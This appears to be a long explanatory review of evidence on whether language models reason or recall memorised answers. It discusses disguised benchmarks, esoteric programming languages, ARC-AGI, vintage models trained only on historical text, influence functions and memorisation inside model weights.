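The first two models have identical scores, although the first has memorised half of the answers and the second none. The third has memorised as many as the first, but its score hardly drops because it can also solve nearly all the questions whose answers it has memorised. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for the leading models on GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have kept the test questions out of the training data for that model alone.

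Some alterations clearly add difficulty. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". This makes a question harder even for someone who knows the answer. A student who knows the capital of Australia can spot "Canberra" at once, but must reject every other city when it is missing. Accuracy dropped by 10% to 93% across 16 models, and models trained for reasoning lost less. The researchers also found that professional translation between English and Spanish made very little difference, which is hard to reconcile with recall of exact wording.

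*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) disguises questions more heavily while keeping their logic, and average scores fell by 41% to 49%. Two computer-science students checked that the versions were equivalent, but equivalent questions can still differ in difficulty. For example, one disguise replaces 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, although Jupiter is the fifth planet from the Sun, not the sixth, and Saturn is the sixth, not the eighth.

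### Languages in disguise

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the added difficulty with problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in a little-known language with translations, and the solver must work out the grammar and translate something new. A model that already knows the language can answer without working out the grammar, so *LingOly-TOO* changes the spelling of the languages.

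Random letter substitutions would hide rules that the solver needs to find. In Turkish, for instance, the vowel in the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel of the word. The ending is -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u, so *ev* (house) becomes *evsiz* and *tuz* (salt) becomes *tuzsuz*. If we swap e with o and i with u throughout, the words become *ovsuz* and *tizsiz*, and the solver can still find the rule. Experts wrote a set of permitted swaps for each of 82 problems. The originals and up to six disguised versions of each problem contained 6,995 questions in total.

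The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems. On the disguised ones, GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.48. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the version of each problem that GPT-5 did worst on, its score fell to 0.29. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the disguised problems when it reasoned at length and 0.30 when it did not.

Three checks help to explain the drop:

- Odd spellings might break into unhelpful tokens. Splitting the text into single characters did not improve the scores of one multilingual model.
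- The models might remember the published answers. Scores fell by a similar amount on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online.
- People might also find the new spellings harder. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original or a disguised problem, and the average score fell from 21.7% to 16.0%.

The second check suggests that the models were using knowledge of the languages rather than remembered answers. Drops were larger for widely spoken languages, at least among the harder problems, and reached 59 percentage points for one Japanese problem. GPT-4o also produced a correct Welsh translation after the researchers had removed the information needed to work it out. Prior knowledge of a language defeats the purpose of the test as much as memorised answers would.

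The human trial complicates the argument, because reasoning models lost 5.8 points on its six problems, almost exactly as much as people did. (For all models together, the main text gives a loss of 8.6 points and the appendix 12.8.) The participants were beginners who found the problems very hard, and random answers would have earned 9.2%, so the disguise removed nearly half of what they scored above chance. On two of the six problems they did slightly better with the disguise. Some of the models' drop probably comes from strangeness alone, but the trial is too small and noisy to measure how much. We also can't tell from it whether skilled solvers' scores would drop, and two Olympiad medallists who checked the problems did not think they had become significantly harder.

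### Programming in unfamiliar languages

A programmer who understands sorting should be able to sort in a new language after reading its manual. Han and colleagues tested this idea with Brainfuck and Befunge, two languages invented as curiosities. Each prompt contained the full rules and some explained examples. Their case for training by RL from the start rests partly on this experiment.

Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat a section until a cell reaches zero. OpenAI's o1 wrote a correct program for copying five characters 95% of the time, but sorted five elements correctly only 1% of the time. With one example in the prompt, it printed two-letter words correctly in 71% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 2%.

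Han and colleagues chose the tasks because they are easy in Python, but their difficulty varies in Brainfuck. Copying five characters takes ten symbols, `,.,.,.,.,.`, which read and print each character in turn. Sorting is much harder because no command compares two numbers. The program has to count both down together to see which reaches zero first, and keep copies because counting down erases the originals. The gap between 95% and 1% therefore reflects both how much each program has to build from scratch and how well o1 transfers what it knows.

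The Befunge results are harder to explain this way. Befunge programs run across a two-dimensional grid, and the language has ordinary arithmetic, so a program for factorials can fit in a few dozen characters. Given ten examples, GPT-4o printed two-letter words perfectly and o1 succeeded 93% of the time. Neither model wrote a correct program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

A larger test, *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), gave similar results. It has 80 problems in each of five such languages. Models that scored 85–95% on standard programming tests scored 0–11% on this one. Solved examples in the prompt made no significant difference, but letting a model run its program and see the errors helped.

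That last finding was an early sign of what models would do when they could use a computer. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six coding agents the problems in four of the languages. The best agent scored 88.4 percentage points higher than the worst, so it must have solved at least 88.4% of the problems. The strongest agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, usually wrote a program in a familiar language to generate the required code, rather than writing that code directly. They then tested and corrected the result.

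A program that generates correct Brainfuck has to capture how Brainfuck works, so the agent arguably didn't cheat by turning an unfamiliar task back into a familiar one. Experienced programmers would probably choose the same approach. The agent seems to have recombined known methods and used the interpreter to catch mistakes. The models that failed earlier mostly had to produce a long, exact string of symbols without trying it out.

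### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

A well-known dispute in 2025 also centered on exact execution. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

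Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium length, but accuracy collapsed to zero as the puzzles grew. Near the collapse, the models began to reason for less time, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The Apple researchers suggested that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle at that size.

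A collapse like this does not by itself show that a model lacks the procedure. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, its chance of completing the puzzle is

p^(2ᴺ − 1)

If each move in the Tower of Hanoi has an independent 0.999 chance of being correct, the chance of solving the puzzle without an error is 97% for five disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. A person who knew the method perfectly could show the same decline through occasional slips.

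Alex Lawsen wrote a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly as a joke and with Claude as a co-author, but it made two serious points. Writing out every move for a large tower could exceed the models' output limits, and some models wrote that they were stopping for that reason. The river puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three had no solution, yet the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one.

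The point about impossible puzzles is decisive for those cases, but the point about output limits is only partly right. A ten-disk tower takes 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Asking for a program is also a different test, because textbooks contain that program. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the tower in stages, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. On solvable river puzzles, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

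The tower results fit Kambhampati's prediction that models become unreliable on longer problems, but the river results do not, because length hardly mattered in the puzzles that had a solution.

### ARC-AGI

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles, introduced in 2019, has its own rule, so none is a variation on a familiar problem. A rule might be to fill every enclosed area in a coloured grid, or to extend a line until it hits an obstacle. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The organisers keep the scored puzzles private, so recalling answers should be almost useless.

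ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on another, and at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games in which the solver also has to discover the goal.

| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 96.0% (February 2026) |
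| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3: about 3% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models: under 1% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it (September 2026) |

Language models did poorly on the first version for about five years, on the second for less than one and on the third for about six months. Failure on a new version has therefore been a poor guide to what models could soon do.

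Later success is also harder to interpret than it seems, because o3 was not the only model trained on ARC puzzles. In December 2025 the ARC Prize organisers noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC conventionally assigns to each digit, although the prompt contained only digits. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

Practice with a format differs from recall, and people also improve at a type of puzzle by doing many of them. After such practice, a high score on the first two versions of ARC-AGI mostly measures how well a model handles new rules within a familiar kind of problem. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing an unfamiliar kind, unless Astra had practised on many similar games.

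## Language models trained only on historical text

Even when researchers change the form of a question, the original answer may still be in the training data. They can exclude it by training models only on text from before a certain date. These models cannot recall later discoveries or write later programming languages from memory. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls them "vintage" language models.

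Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known test of this kind at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), which summarised a *Nature* feature. He suggested training a language model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

If a model trained only on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity, that would rule out recall. But physicists could already read about special relativity, Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, the mathematics of curved spaces, and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Putting these together took Einstein eight years, but a model that did it might still have been recombining published ideas.

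### talkie and the Python test

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works up to that date. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text.

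Their most direct test of generalisation was programming in Python, a language from 1991. They took the problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and compared vintage and modern models in pairs, from small training runs to large ones. Each problem went as follows:

1. The prompt began with a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples.
2. It ended with an unfinished function, giving only its name, its inputs and a comment on what it should do.
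3. The model had 100 attempts at completing the function, and one correct attempt was enough (pass@100).

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but they improved slowly and steadily as training runs grew. Levine and colleagues plot the scores without listing them. Their chart's scale ends at 25%, so even the modern models presumably failed most of the problems.

Web text includes code, so the gap between the twins shows how much earlier training on Python helps, not that modern text makes a model better at reasoning. A twin trained on web text without code would be a fairer comparison.

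The most interesting success was a function named `decode_shift`. The prompt included a matching function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that reverses it. The core of the encoding function is

`((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")`

Here `ord` turns a letter into its numerical code, which is 97 for "a" and 120 for "x", and `%` gives the remainder after division. To encode "x", the program computes 120 + 5 − 97 = 28, takes the remainder after dividing by 26, which is 2, and adds 97 to get 99, the code for "c". The vintage model copied this line and changed `+ 5` to `- 5`. To decode "c", the new line computes 99 − 5 − 97 = −3, takes the remainder after dividing by 26, which is 23 in Python, and adds 97 to get 120, the code for "x".

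Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since a model trained on old books about arithmetic and ciphers could have learned that subtraction undoes addition. The result also involved a little luck, because in some other languages, such as C, the remainder would be −3 and the same line would print a stray symbol.

With 100 attempts, though, a model could also produce the right function without understanding much. The line contains three plus or minus signs, and changing just one of them works only if it is the first. Suppose a model copied the line unchanged in 98% of its attempts and flipped one of the three signs at random in the other 2%. It would have a 49% chance of producing the right function at least once. Levine and colleagues don't say how many attempts succeeded, or how often the model changed the wrong sign. Those counts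 would help to show whether the model succeeded through understanding or by chance.

The researchers are cautious about the test as a whole. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt, and none required planning several steps in the new language. The results rule out recall of Python programs from training, and are consistent with a model applying ideas it already has in notation it has just seen.

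### Text from after the cutoff

These conclusions depend on the training data containing no text from after the cutoff, but some later text got into talkie's. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model gave Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of the laws he signed, with the wrong year for two of them. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

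Later text can get into the training data when an archive misdates a document or an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing word sequences that looked out of place for the period, but some later text got through.

In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tried to be stricter. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, but the model still reproduced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both errors to a flaw in the library records. For journals and other series, the recorded date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can appear to be from the nineteenth century.

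To compare leakage across models, Luo and colleagues tested them on 1,744 historical events, some from before each model's cutoff and some from after. Talkie's chat version gave correct details about 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones (about nine events). When an answer also had to include the right year, the figures were 34.5% and 0.0%. TypewriterLM's best figure for later events was lower, at 0.3%, but it also did much worse on the earlier ones.

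So the leaks are small, which makes them an unlikely explanation for the Python results. A leak could more easily invalidate a test like Hassabis's, because one physics textbook included by mistake could contain the whole answer. A model's failure to describe an event also doesn't prove that the event is missing from its data, since talkie failed to describe nearly half of the events its data was supposed to cover.

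Later training can also bring in modern influence. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to answer questions by training it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books rather than ordinary chat data. But they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller talkie wrote in the style of internet lists after this stage. Luo and colleagues instead required nearly every word of an example answer to appear in the historical passage it came from, although Claude wrote the first thousand questions.

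### Scanning errors and old-fashioned prose

Other differences may make vintage models look worse at reasoning than they are. All of talkie's training text comes from printed pages, and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes in transcribing them. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the historical text.

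The subject matter differs too. On standard tests, talkie did worse than its modern twin on average, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of wording separately. They used HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible of four continuations of a short description. They kept only questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s.

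| Model | Latest training text | Modern wording | Wording of the 1800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The modern models lost 7 and 12 percentage points, while GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM gained about 4. Talkie also gained slightly, but that could be chance. If the rewriting had simply made the questions harder, every model should have done worse. This comparison, which most of the tests with disguised questions lacked, shows that familiar wording can matter a good deal even when the situation in the question stays much the same. A vintage model's low score on a modern test may therefore partly reflect trouble with modern English.

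Luo and colleagues also gave the models school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles despite the shared abbreviation. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on the harder set, about the same as GPT-2 XL, and Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of nontrivial reasoning. But most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Talkie's 35.6% is better evidence of reasoning, though Qwen3-4B scored 51.6% with less than a third as many weights.

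The vintage models are also very small by current standards. A common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per weight per token, puts talkie's training at about 2 × 10²² operations, one fifteenth as many as for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If a model this size fails to discover general relativity, we learn almost nothing about whether the cutoff or the training method caused the failure, because a modern model of the same size would not make major discoveries in physics either.

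Levine and colleagues hoped to release a vintage model at GPT-3's level in the summer of 2026, but they do not appear to have done so by early December. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, which they think would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Physics from before Einstein

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to Hassabis's test with an earlier cutoff. As part of a project named Machina Mirabilis, Hla built GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights, and trained it first on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether the model could arrive at quantum theory and special and general relativity when shown some of the evidence behind them.

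One piece of evidence was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were only a wave, brighter light should throw the electrons out with more energy. In fact, brighter light releases more electrons, and only light of a higher frequency gives each one more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets of size

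E = hf

where f is the frequency and h is a constant.

*Science and Technology Daily* reports that GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to the idea of packets, but Einstein's explanation works because it ties each packet's energy to the light's frequency, and the reported answer does not. The idea of separate pieces of light was also not new, since Newton had thought that light was made of particles and many books from before 1900 discuss the theory. Most of the time the model failed, writing plausible sentences in the style of old physics texts without working out how the phenomena were related.

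To test the model on general relativity, Hla gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed elevator, who cannot tell whether their weight comes from gravity or from the elevator accelerating upwards through empty space. Much of the originality of general relativity lies in seeing that this matters. The prompt therefore supplied a large part of the discovery, and even a correct answer would have shown less than Hassabis's test requires.

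Hla later extended the cutoff to 1905. In *GPT-1905*, published under the name mhla, Hla says that this model's training text covers Planck's early work, which introduced the constant h, but not special relativity or the photon. The model has the same number of weights as GPT-1900 and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Hla's description includes no results for it on relativity or quantum theory.

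Some researchers expect larger models to fail as well. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by finding patterns in data, because there was too little data, or by deduction, because deduction needs premises. In Zahavy's view, Einstein had to "jump" from experience to new premises. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly prove what follows from those premises, but considers it structurally incapable of finding them.

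Zahavy's argument is reasonable as an account of what Einstein did, but less convincing about what a language model can't do. Scientific writing contains many proposed explanations, so a model that learns to continue such writing will propose explanations too, as GPT-1900 did. Whether any of them are good depends on what the model has learned, and results from small models that mostly fail cannot settle that. AI systems have also begun to solve open mathematical problems, but people had already posed those problems, so this success does not directly test Zahavy's claim.

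An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues is better evidence for Zahavy's side. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, the model learned something useful about the orbits, but instead of finding Newton's law it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. Although data was plentiful and the rule was simple, prediction alone did not lead to the general rule. The result resembles the incoherent street map that Vafa and colleagues recovered from a model trained on taxi routes.

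### Reinforcement learning with a historical model

Hla has also applied RL to GPT-1900. Hla trained one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, on observations that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The model had to reason about why the old theory fails. The training used REINFORCE, the basic form of the usual RL update rule. The model scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation. Hla recommends a later version, v11, as the best.

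It is hard to tell how much of this the model worked out from old physics. The training history in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* shows that these models were also trained on physics texts from up to 1905, which may have included Planck's work from 1900, in which energy already comes in packets. Luo and colleagues add that Hla taught GPT-1900 to follow instructions using answers that modern language models had written freely. Hla has since prepared a version, described in mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, whose further physics training also stops at 1900. It is meant to lead to another round of RL.

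Even if all the training text is correctly dated, later knowledge can reach the model through the rewards. A grader who knows quantum theory will give higher scores to answers that resemble it, and over thousands of attempts the model can learn to produce such answers. The person choosing the prompts can also steer the model towards the theory. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that an expert committee choose an unseen historical breakthrough and give the system a curated collection of what people knew before it. If the developers don't know which breakthrough to expect, they can't design the rewards or examples around it.

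Mathematics would allow a cleaner experiment, because a program can check a calculation or a proof without revealing any physics from after 1911. Developers could train a vintage model by RL on checkable problems and then test it on science it has never read about. Nobody appears to have trained a vintage model this way on the scale used for today's reasoning models. A model the size of talkie might also solve too few of the problems for RL to help.

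## Tracing answers back to training documents and weights

Withholding text from training is a direct test but an expensive one, because every new question about the data needs a newly trained model. Influence functions are a cheaper substitute. They estimate how a trained model's answer would change if one training document had been missing or had counted for more. The basic formula is

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x ; θ)

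where x is the document, θ the weights and L the training loss. The quantity we want to explain is f, for instance the log-probability the model gives its answer. The last factor describes how the document pulls on the weights, and the first describes how f responds when the weights move. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place.

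For example, suppose a model's only weight is the average of 100 numbers. The average is 10, and one of the numbers is 60. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1, and the influence of that number on the average is 60 − 10 = 50. Because it is one of 100 numbers, the formula predicts that removing it will lower the average by 50/100, or 0.5. The actual fall is 0.505. For a language model with 7 billion weights, H would have 7 billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

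### Documents that state answers and documents that show methods

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They took 5 million 512-token documents from the pretraining data and estimated how much each one influenced the models' answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines through two points, and simple equations. The models usually got these types of questions right.

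The researchers then searched for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger one, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions.

The influential documents for reasoning questions more often showed how to do the calculation. For example, one highly influential document for questions about the slope of a line was a JavaScript function that calculates the slope through (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) as (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Documents giving the method, in code or mathematics, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, while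 answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Questions worded like the reasoning questions but requiring no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern, so similar wording is not its main cause.

This is good evidence against recall of stored answers to these questions. It doesn't distinguish recombination from a general procedure, because a model that has read the slope formula and applies it to new numbers could be doing either. The questions were also easy, and none had a fraction as its answer.

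The absence of answers from the highly ranked documents is weaker evidence than the presence of methods. When Ruis and colleagues searched more widely in the 5 million documents, they found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, although they found individual steps for 13. For slopes and equations they found just three steps, so there were few answers that could have ranked highly. The sample was also a small part of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the most influential documents could lie outside it. They consider this unlikely, partly because a model probably wouldn't need rare documents to subtract small numbers.

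Individual documents generally mattered less for reasoning than for facts. Unexpectedly, though, the top-ranked documents in the larger model held a larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also say the result could be noise.

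### Checking influence scores by changing the data

Influence scores are estimates, and the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that Ruis and colleagues did not verify that the highly ranked pretraining documents had the property that mattered. In one check on fine-tuning data, Ruis and colleagues found that removing the most influential examples and retraining the model lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

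Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. This let them check whether influence functions picked out the sentences that had taught the model that fact or pattern. On average the highly ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

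Even for facts, the most influential document may not be the one that states the answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied a model with 8 billion weights and found that many influential documents stated the fact, while others supported the answer indirectly, for example by making a name or a type of answer more familiar. They also found that as models grew and trained on more text, the most influential documents were more often ones that stated the fact.

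*LoRIF* (2026) later made influence functions usable on a larger model, with 70 billion weights, but traced its answers to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples rather than to pretraining text. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) also examined fine-tuning, and found that difficult mathematics examples helped with code as well as mathematics. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison by Ruis and colleagues on the pretraining data of a much larger model.

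Experiments that change the training data more directly support the idea that models learn reusable methods. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract procedures before ordinary text, which improved their later performance on language, code and informal mathematics. In a 2024 study described by Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase of the form "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data. The model still learned the construction, apparently from related ones.

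### Removing recitation from the weights

Another approach looks for memorisation in the weights themselves. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025). The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction.

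Averaging curvature over many texts makes shared mechanisms stand out, while directions in the weights that are used for particular passages look flat. A direction that helps a model recite one passage may have very high curvature on that passage and almost none elsewhere. If its curvature is 1,000 on one text in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its average is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 5 on every text has an average of 5.

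Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. They then removed the flatter components from parts of three of its 32 layers, the stages through which a transformer processes its input. The share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could continue word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its exact recall of famous quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

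| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The logic tasks included a made-up language whose rules appeared in the prompt, so the model could not have relied on remembering the language. The model mostly retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%.

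In one arithmetic problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model still used the right method, writing the same steps as the original and reaching 80 and 160, but it added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The loss of arithmetic does not show that the model had memorised its sums. A precise adding mechanism would also look flat on average, because it would operate only when a text contains numbers. Merullo and colleagues mention both possibilities and say they can only speculate about which is right. Curvature may also matter less than their explanation implies. A simpler edit that ignored it reduced recitation about as much in this model, though it worked less well on quotations in a smaller one. With either edit, the model lost most of its ability to recite but kept much of its general ability, so the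 two cannot depend on exactly the same weights.

### Memorised wrong answers

The two abilities can still overlap. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied this overlap by giving small transformers wrong answers to memorise. They trained one model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the correct one in every digit, so the model could not get it by adding.

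The model first learned to add. Early in training, it gave the correct answers even to the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen those answers. It began to memorise the wrong labels later, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding new numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues then examined how the trained model produced a memorised wrong answer. They used the activity in each layer to find the first digit the model would give if that layer were the last. One layer before the end, this was the correct digit in about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit in about 10%. At the last layer, it was the correct digit in about 0% and the memorised digit in about 100%. The model had apparently computed much of the correct answer and then replaced it with the memorised one.

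The researchers saw how this happened in individual neurons, the simple units within a layer. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before the model memorised the wrong answers, one neuron responded strongly to sums in a range that included 7564. Afterwards, it still responded to most of that range, but its response to this sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier responses, the model lost many of its memorised answers but could still add.

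A second task used questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model must work out that the mentor is Drew to answer correctly. When Du and colleagues removed the information about Drew from the model's internal activity, the model also became worse at producing the wrong answers it had memorised, even though it could have linked those questions directly to their answers without identifying Drew.

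These results help explain why Goodfire could suppress recitation and leave most logical reasoning intact. In Du and colleagues' models, the memorised answers depended on both the general mechanism and small adjustments to it. Removing the adjustments left the mechanism working, but damaging the mechanism also harmed the memorised answers. It is unknown whether this is true of OLMo-2, because Du and colleagues' models were tiny and trained only on the two tasks.

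### Knights and knaves

Memorisation can also increase while a model gets better at solving new problems. Xie, Huang and colleagues studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Zoe says Oliver is a knave, and Oliver says they are both knights. If Oliver were telling the truth, Zoe would be a knight, but then her statement would be false. So Oliver is a knave and Zoe is a knight.

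Xie and colleagues changed one statement, or part of one, so that the puzzle had a different solution but similar difficulty. They defined a memorisation score as

(puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) / all puzzles

After fine-tuning on up to 1,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles of each size, from two people to eight, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini solved most of their training puzzles, but their memorisation score reached about 50% on puzzles with eight people. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the definitions were changed so that knights lied, although a model following the stated rules should have been able to handle that change.

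But the models also improved on puzzles they had never seen, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those in training. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Random guessing would get all eight roles right once in 256 tries. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so stored answers cannot explain the improvement.

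The memorisation score is easy to misread because it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a model solves 40% of its training puzzles in their original form and 10% after they are changed. Later it solves 100% of the originals and 50% of the changed versions. Its score has risen from 30% to 50%, even though it solves five times as many changed puzzles. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama 3 8B. Its score rose during training, but among the puzzles it solved, the share it failed after a change became smaller.

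They also looked for signs of reasoning inside Llama 3 8B by training a probe to distinguish true statements about a puzzle from false ones. The probe was nearly perfect in the middle layers, but they measured its accuracy on the same 400 statements used to fit it. With thousands of internal values as input, a probe could separate 400 statements partly by chance. The model's performance on new puzzles is stronger evidence that it learned something general.

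### Addition on a circle

Researchers need a task simple enough to analyse completely before they can describe what a general procedure looks like inside a network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

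The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It does this at several speeds, and gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms

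cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

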